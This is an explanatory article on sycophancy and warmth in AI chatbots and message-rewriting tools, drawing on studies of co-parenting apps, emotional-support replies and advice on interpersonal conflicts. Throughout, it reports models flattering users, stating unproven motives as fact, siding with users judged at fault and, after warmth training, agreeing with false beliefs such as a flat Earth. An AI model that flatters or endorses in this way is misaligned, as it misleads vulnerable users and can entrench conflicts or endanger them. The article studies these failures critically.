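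Kennedy says BestInterest saves every original message and includes it in reports for court. He told Kids First Co-Parenting that the judge will see what the co-parent wrote even if the user never read it. That protects the evidence but could also hurt the user. Suppose the mother does go to court, and the record shows that she warned the father in March and that he forgot the inhaler again in April. He would look as though he had ignored her, when he saw only a sentence about the inhaler. To be fair to him, the record would need to include the version he saw and when, if ever, he opened the original.

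The record can mislead in the other direction when the sender uses the software. BestInterest also reviews outgoing messages and promises on its App Store page that they will be "calm, collected, and court-ready". Kennedy told Karen Covy that the app doesn't save the angry first draft, because the parent never sent it. OurFamilyWizard keeps drafts private too. This is reasonable for a parent who is trying to behave better, and it spares the other parent the abuse. But an abusive parent can use the same feature to look reasonable in writing while continuing the abuse at handovers or by phone.

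Irving cites earlier research in which some fathers did this without AI, writing messages to make themselves look good or the mother look bad, with future parenting arrangements in mind. *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance* (2026), a later study by Irving and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 separated mothers and identifies record-keeping as a key way both to control a former partner and to resist control. If either parent can have software write their messages, a judge who reads six months of courteous ones will learn less about how that parent behaves.

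## When warm wording helps and when it only flatters

A chatbot's kind reply can be as hard to interpret as a co-parent's courteous messages, because a reply that comforts someone and one that persuades them of something false can have exactly the same tone.

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that her manager emailed about the late report just to humiliate her. The chatbot could do four things:

- **Soothe her:** "You don't have to sort this out tonight."
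- **Validate her feeling:** "It makes sense that the email stung."
- **Offer another interpretation:** "She may have needed the report for a meeting that morning."
- **Endorse her account:** "She wanted to embarrass you."

The model can soothe Ruth or validate her feeling without knowing anything about the manager. The other two replies are about the manager's motive, which the model can't know. "She may have" leaves Ruth free to disagree, but "She wanted to" states Ruth's suspicion as fact. If Ruth believes it, she will probably find it harder to warn her manager the next time she is running late.

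Endorsement isn't always sycophantic. If the manager had copied in the whole office and called Ruth lazy, it would be reasonable to agree that the manager had humiliated her. A model can also flatter Ruth without endorsing anything, for example by calling her the best employee her manager has.

Validation can become endorsement. *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) defines validation as covering a person's thoughts and actions as well as their feelings, and telling someone that a thought makes sense is close to agreeing with it.

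Models may also validate too readily. Pang and colleagues had two small models read conversations and decide whether the next reply should validate the speaker, then compared the answers with what people did. Llama 3.1 8B, given no examples, picked out 94% of the moments when a person had validated. But only 38% of the moments it picked were right, and random guessing would have been right 36% of the time. These figures are rough, because a classifier had labelled most of the conversations and people agreed with its labels on timing only 72% of the time. Larger models may judge the timing better.

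### What 8,930 replies did

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) measured soothing, reframing and endorsement separately. They took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer each post three times, once with no special instructions, once with a short prompt saying it was the writer's close friend, and once with a short prompt saying it was the writer's licensed therapist.

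Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, looked for nine behaviours in each reply and scored the strength of any they found from 1 to 4. Chi and colleagues had usable ratings from both for 8,930 replies. They sorted the nine behaviours into three groups with factor analysis, a method for finding measures that rise and fall together. The table shows how much each prompt changed the scores, in standard deviations, compared with no special instructions:

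| Group | What the reply does | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Says the feeling is understandable, calms the person or affirms their worth | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | Offers another interpretation, explains the reaction or disputes the person's view of who is to blame | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agrees about who is to blame, states a guess about motives or the future as fact, or raises the emotional temperature | +0.21 | −0.10 |

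Validation counts as soothing here because replies that did one usually did the other. But endorsement had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04), so a reader can't tell from how comforting a reply is whether it also takes their side.

Both prompts made the model more soothing, but the therapist prompt made it reframe more and endorse less, while the friend prompt did the reverse. These shifts were modest. The "friend" was 13 percentage points more likely than the "therapist" to treat an unproven interpretation as fact and 7 points more likely to agree about blame, but it was not reliably more likely to heighten the emotion. Most of the extra endorsement was therefore expressed calmly, without the outrage that might have made a reader suspicious.

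People who were venting got more endorsement than people who asked for advice, and the difference in endorsement between friend and therapist was larger for them. Someone who wants a friendly listener after an argument is therefore especially likely to be told they were right.

Chi and colleagues then tested whether people notice. Two annotators with clinical training coded 60 replies, and 94 American adults without that training rated a set that included those 60. The trained annotators agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour. By majority vote, the lay raters identified 18 of these (60%), along with 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. They rated the friend and therapist replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

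The 60% comes from only 30 instances, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators often disagreed about endorsement too. Their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for soothing. The lay raters were reading about strangers' troubles, and someone in the middle of a quarrel might be worse at noticing that a reply has taken their side, or might be better because they know what they left out of the story.

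The scores don't show whether an endorsement was a mistake, because Chi and colleagues told the judging models to ignore whether a reply was the right thing to say. This matters most for people who blame themselves. Suppose Ruth says, correctly, that she should have warned her manager, and the model replies, "You didn't do anything wrong." The reply flatters her, but it counts as reframing because it disputes her judgment. A model could therefore get a low endorsement score while excusing everyone who admits a fault.

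Chi and colleagues measured only the replies. They think endorsement could make a conflict or a bad mood worse, but they didn't follow anyone to find out.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also train a model to be warm instead of relying on a prompt. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

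Next they gave the original and warm models questions with known answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

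The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. Warm models were also more likely to go along with a user's mistake. When the question included a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, their error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

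To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept nearly all their general knowledge and mathematical ability, so they had not simply become less capable.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting each other when they want to seem warm, and that a model trained on human writing learns the two habits together. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that GPT-4o's rewrites softened some of the facts despite the instructions, as Apple's writing tools did. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

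These results don't give an error rate for today's chatbots. The five models date from 2024, and a large developer may use more careful training. Most tone buttons probably rely on a prompt, and when Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a prompt, accuracy fell less, and less consistently. But the extra errors when users were sad are worrying for any tool people use when they feel low.

A reply can also be warm and factually correct without helping. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models, each in conversations with 500 simulated users. The most common failure was surface warmth without real support. Empty encouragement and forced positivity were among the most frequent faults of almost every model.

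In an illustration from the paper, a simulated woman who is getting married next year says she is terrified of marriage. She fears losing control of her life and least wants to be told that she is overthinking it. The warmest of three sample replies is that the fear is normal and the couple will be very happy. She answers only "mm." When a plainer reply suggests that marriage may look to her like giving up her say, she starts to talk about control.

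The warm reply calls her fear normal, which looks like validation, but it uses the word to close the subject. Liu and colleagues trained the simulated users to withdraw when a model judged, lectured or rushed them, so the users' responses can't show how a real person would react. The study also had no human counsellors for comparison.

One of their results suggests why models might avoid honesty. With other abilities held constant, users revealed less to models that were better at challenging them and more to models that were better at leaving a question open. If real users behave the same way, a developer who rewards models for getting users to reveal more could discourage useful disagreement.

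### Saying "you were wrong" kindly

A model's reply can be tactful without being deferential. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deference from conversational receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view even if you still disagree. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other view, looks for common ground and avoids sounding too certain.

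Researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the top comment said they were. A model rewrote these comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and it succeeded in keeping the verdict in 97.9% of cases. Yet the rewritten comments scored higher on four common measures of sycophancy, which count things like validation, indirectness and a positive tone. A comment could therefore score as more sycophantic because it was polite, even if it still told the person they were wrong.

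Isley and colleagues then showed 200 people pairs of replies with the same verdict. Readers rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. Even readers who agreed that the person was in the wrong preferred the receptive versions. For replies originally written by a model, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because most were already tactful.

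This supports warm wording for hard messages, but the readers were guessing whether a stranger would listen. Isley and colleagues also left out posts about abuse, where tactfully explaining the other person's side could do more harm.

The study's most useful result for a rewriting tool is that models favored the user less when they wrote an answer first and made it more receptive afterwards than when they were told to be receptive from the start. The models judged each conflict twice, once from the user's own account and once from a neutral description. A score of 0.5 meant that a model was equally strict both times, and a higher score meant that it was easier on the user when judging from the user's account. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 with no special instructions, 0.56 when told to be more receptive, and 0.48 when it made its answer more receptive after writing it. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored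 0.49, 0.54 and 0.50 under the same three conditions.

A tool could do something similar with the mother's text about the inhaler. It would first list the points that must be kept: Ben has no inhaler, and she will go to court if it happens again. Then it would change the tone and check the result against the list. Nobody in this study tested the method on hostile messages, and keeping a verdict is easier than keeping every detail of a threat. But the method is a better plan than asking for warmth and accuracy in one instruction.

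### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people who receive agreeable advice. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On posts where Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still affirmed the writer's actions 51% of the time.

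This seems to conflict with the scores close to 0.5 that Isley and colleagues found. Newer models may have improved, but the two teams also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues compared models with human verdicts, while Isley and colleagues compared each model with itself. A model that is lenient with everybody would count as sycophantic by the first measure and impartial by the second.

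Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit readers had found them at fault, and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of an affirming reply compared with a non-affirming one:

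| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral style | About 62% higher | About 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | About 43% higher | About 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | About 25% higher | About 10% lower |

Making amends included apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also trusted the affirming replies more and were more willing to use the model again.

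The effect was smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them. The comparison was between two kinds of advice, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. People reported their intentions straight afterwards, so the results don't show who actually apologised.

The experiment on style is the most relevant to warm rewriting. Whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The reply's agreement with them is what changed their judgment. This fits the results of Isley and colleagues, whose tactful replies kept the criticism. Asking for warmth still carries a risk, though, because Isley and colleagues, like Ibrahim and colleagues, found that it can change what a model says as well as how it says it.

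Surveys suggest that people who use chatbots for emotional support notice some of this. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns, most of whom were also getting professional care. Three quarters said their conversations with AI were often or very often helpful. Most of those who had received warmth or a reframe thought an AI should offer it.

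About 74% of participants had experienced sycophancy, and of the 15 behaviours in the survey it had the strongest link to bad outcomes (0.39), such as feeling worse afterwards. Participants rated honesty about uncertainty as what mattered most in a supportive reply, at 4.46 out of 5. Respectful pushback got 4.21, and emotional warmth came last at 3.99.

That ranking seems to conflict with the experiments, in which people preferred affirming replies. People may want honesty in general and still enjoy agreement. They can also report only the sycophancy they noticed, and the lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues missed two in five instances of endorsement. The link with bad outcomes may also run the other way, since people who came away feeling worse have more reason to remember a reply as flattery.

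Evidence about long-term use is thinner. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, studied 18 people over six months, though only eight kept diaries. Participants valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, but also described one-sided validation that distorted how they saw things. Some knew about the problem but carried on because they had no better support. Vecchione and colleagues also cite research linking long exposure to sycophantic AI with less satisfaction in interactions with other people.

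### Softening cruelty, self-blame and abuse

The effect of a softer account depends on whose harshness the model is softening.

Warm wording can also excuse the user's own cruelty. Suppose the mother sends her text about the inhaler and later asks a chatbot whether she went too far. The reply "You were frightened for Ben, and anyone would have snapped" may be true about her fear, but it excuses the insult. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that she would then be less inclined to apologise. A better reply would acknowledge her fear and still say that the insult was unfair.

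Softening Ruth's claim that she is a complete failure could help her. But her guilt about keeping quiet fits what she did and gives her a reason to speak up next time. A model that treats all self-criticism as distortion would remove that guilt along with the claim.

In workplace research published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Brett Ford and Francis Flynn argued that guilt and shame help to restrain bad behaviour. They found that people who reappraised these feelings could become more likely to harm their organisation than people who suppressed them. This shows that feeling less guilty is not always an improvement, but it doesn't show that reappraisal is worse than facing guilt and putting things right.

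A user who says an ex-partner threatened them may be reading the situation correctly. If the model answers that the ex-partner was probably just upset, it invalidates the user's account. This is different from sycophancy, because the model is not agreeing with the user or trying to please them. It may even be trying to avoid sycophancy by giving the other side of the story.

A test for endorsement would miss this mistake. In the scoring guide that Chi and colleagues used, one example of a clear reappraisal is a reply saying that people sometimes react defensively when stressed. That thought could help after a sharp remark from a friend. After a threat, it could persuade someone to ignore a danger, and it would still count as reframing under the guide. Message filters can cause the same harm by softening a threat before the user has read it.

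### Three statements, nine replies

These invented replies test the distinction on short messages that give the model very little to go on:

| The user writes | Flattering | Dismissive | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm worthless." | "You're amazing, and anyone who can't see it doesn't deserve you." | "Everyone feels like that sometimes. You'll be fine tomorrow." | "That's a painful thing to believe about yourself. Did something happen today, or have you felt like this for a while?" |
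| "I shouted at my son." | "You're a wonderful parent. He must have pushed you to your limit." | "All parents shout. Don't dwell on it." | "It sounds as though that's bothering you. What happened, and how is he now?" |
| "He threatened me." | "You're stronger than he is. He wouldn't dare." | "He was probably just upset and didn't mean it." | "That sounds frightening. Are you safe right now? What did he say he would do?" |

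The flattering reply to "I'm worthless" contradicts the user with praise from a model that has no information about them, and people with low self-esteem have good reason to doubt that praise. The dismissive reply may be meant as reassurance, but it treats the belief as a passing mood.

To reply usefully, the model needs to find out what the belief is based on. If the user describes one bad day at work, the model can help them look at that day. If they have felt this way for years, a quick reframe is unlikely to convince them. The user's answer may also reveal thoughts of suicide, and the model should ask about these directly if it suspects them. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six replies to a message about suicidal thoughts. The most popular reply acknowledged the person first and then gave standard crisis resources. In the same survey, people whose chatbot had suggested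 contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, though this doesn't prove that the suggestion was the reason.

When a parent writes "I shouted at my son", the flattering reply blames the child and the dismissive one tells the parent to forget it. Both could remove guilt that the parent needs. But the message doesn't show whether the parent did anything wrong. If the boy was about to run into the road, shouting was right. So a question about what happened should come before any suggestion to apologize.

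Suppose the parent answers that the boy spilled juice, they called him stupid, and he cried. One possible reply is, "You were worn out, and he still didn't deserve that. You could tell him you're sorry and that he isn't stupid." This validates the parent's tiredness without excusing the insult. If the parent says this happens every day, or that they are afraid of hurting him, one apology isn't enough and they need help from someone else.

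The flattering reply to "He threatened me" is the most dangerous of the nine. It praises the user and makes a prediction about a man the model has no direct information about. A user who believes it might meet him alone. The dismissive reply makes the opposite guess about his state of mind but could have the same result.

The useful reply asks about safety first because the user may have to act at once. If they are in danger, the model should help them reach emergency services. If not, it could suggest keeping the exact words of the threat where the man who made it can't find them, and contacting a domestic violence service if he is a partner or ex-partner. It should not offer to make the threat sound gentler.

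A useful reply can still annoy people. Someone who writes "I'm worthless" may be tired of questions and want a kind word first. A model can offer one, as long as it is based only on what the person has said.

### When the user has been wronged

A model that never took sides would fail some of the people who most need support. Chi and colleagues write that moral agreement can be appropriate when someone has treated the user unfairly, and that tentative agreement can help build trust. The woman who saw her husband with someone else needed her therapist to consider that she might be right.

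People who have been explaining away a partner's aggression also have their own doubts. If one of them finally writes "He threatened me, but I suppose I provoked him", a neutral reply about two sides to every conflict would strengthen the excuse. Replying "You aren't to blame for his threat" endorses the first half of the sentence and reframes the second, and the user probably needs both.

The experiments on sycophantic advice don't count against this. For the imagined conflicts, the researchers chose cases where readers had found the participant at fault, so affirmation was misleading by design. In the live chats, nobody established who was right. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, so their being less willing to apologise was not necessarily a bad result.

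The model receives only one side of the story. A man who has been threatening his ex-partner can also write "she threatened me", and he may believe it. Making the model more sceptical of everyone can't solve this problem, because people who are wrongly doubted may be in danger.

A model can be careful about what it endorses. The scoring guide used by Chi and colleagues separates judging an act from claiming to know someone's motives, and it rates condemning an act as milder than condemning a person's character. By that standard, "If he said he would hurt you, that was wrong" is a limited endorsement, because it depends on what the user reported and is about what the man did. "He's a monster who has never cared about you" goes much further, and the model has no evidence for it.

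The model can also consider what would happen if the account were false. Advice on how to stay safe and keep a record of threats would usually do little harm. Encouraging someone to confront the other person, or to cut off a child's contact with a parent, could do serious harm, so the model should have much more information before it agrees.
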